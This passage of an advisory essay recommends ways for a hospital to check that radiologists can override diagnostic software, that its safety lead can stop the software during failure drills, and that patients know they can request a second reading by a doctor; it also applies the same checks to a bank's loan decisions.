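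Low scores for control need a different response. If many radiologists doubt that they could correct the record, an inspector should enter some test corrections and check whether they take effect. If they do, the hospital needs to tell its staff, and if they don't, it should stop using the software until they do. If radiologists fear trouble for overriding the software, the hospital has to deal with their managers, because more training in how the software works would not address that fear.

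A questionnaire is the wrong tool for the safety lead. Only one or two people hold this role, so they can't answer anonymously and an average would mean little. The hospital should run a drill a few times a year, sometimes at night, in which the software appears to fail and the safety lead has to notice the failure and stop the software. If she hesitates, an interview afterwards could show whether it was because she lacked information, authority or confidence.

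Patients need their own questions. Once a year, the hospital could ask 200 patients whose scans went through the software whether they knew this and whether they knew they could request a second reading. It could add Colquitt's items on voice, influence and appeal, reworded for a diagnosis. To find out whether patients really have control over these things, it should follow a sample of requests and record how many led to a reading by a doctor, how long this took and how often the diagnosis changed. It shouldn't compare patients' scores with radiologists', because the two groups answer different questions.

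A bank could do the same with its loan officers and rejected applicants. It never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid, so its test cases should contain errors it can verify, such as a wrong income figure or a debt that belongs to someone else.

After two years, the hospital should review whether the questionnaire has led to anything that the tests, drills and logs would have missed. If it has not, the hospital should drop it and spend the time on more test scans.
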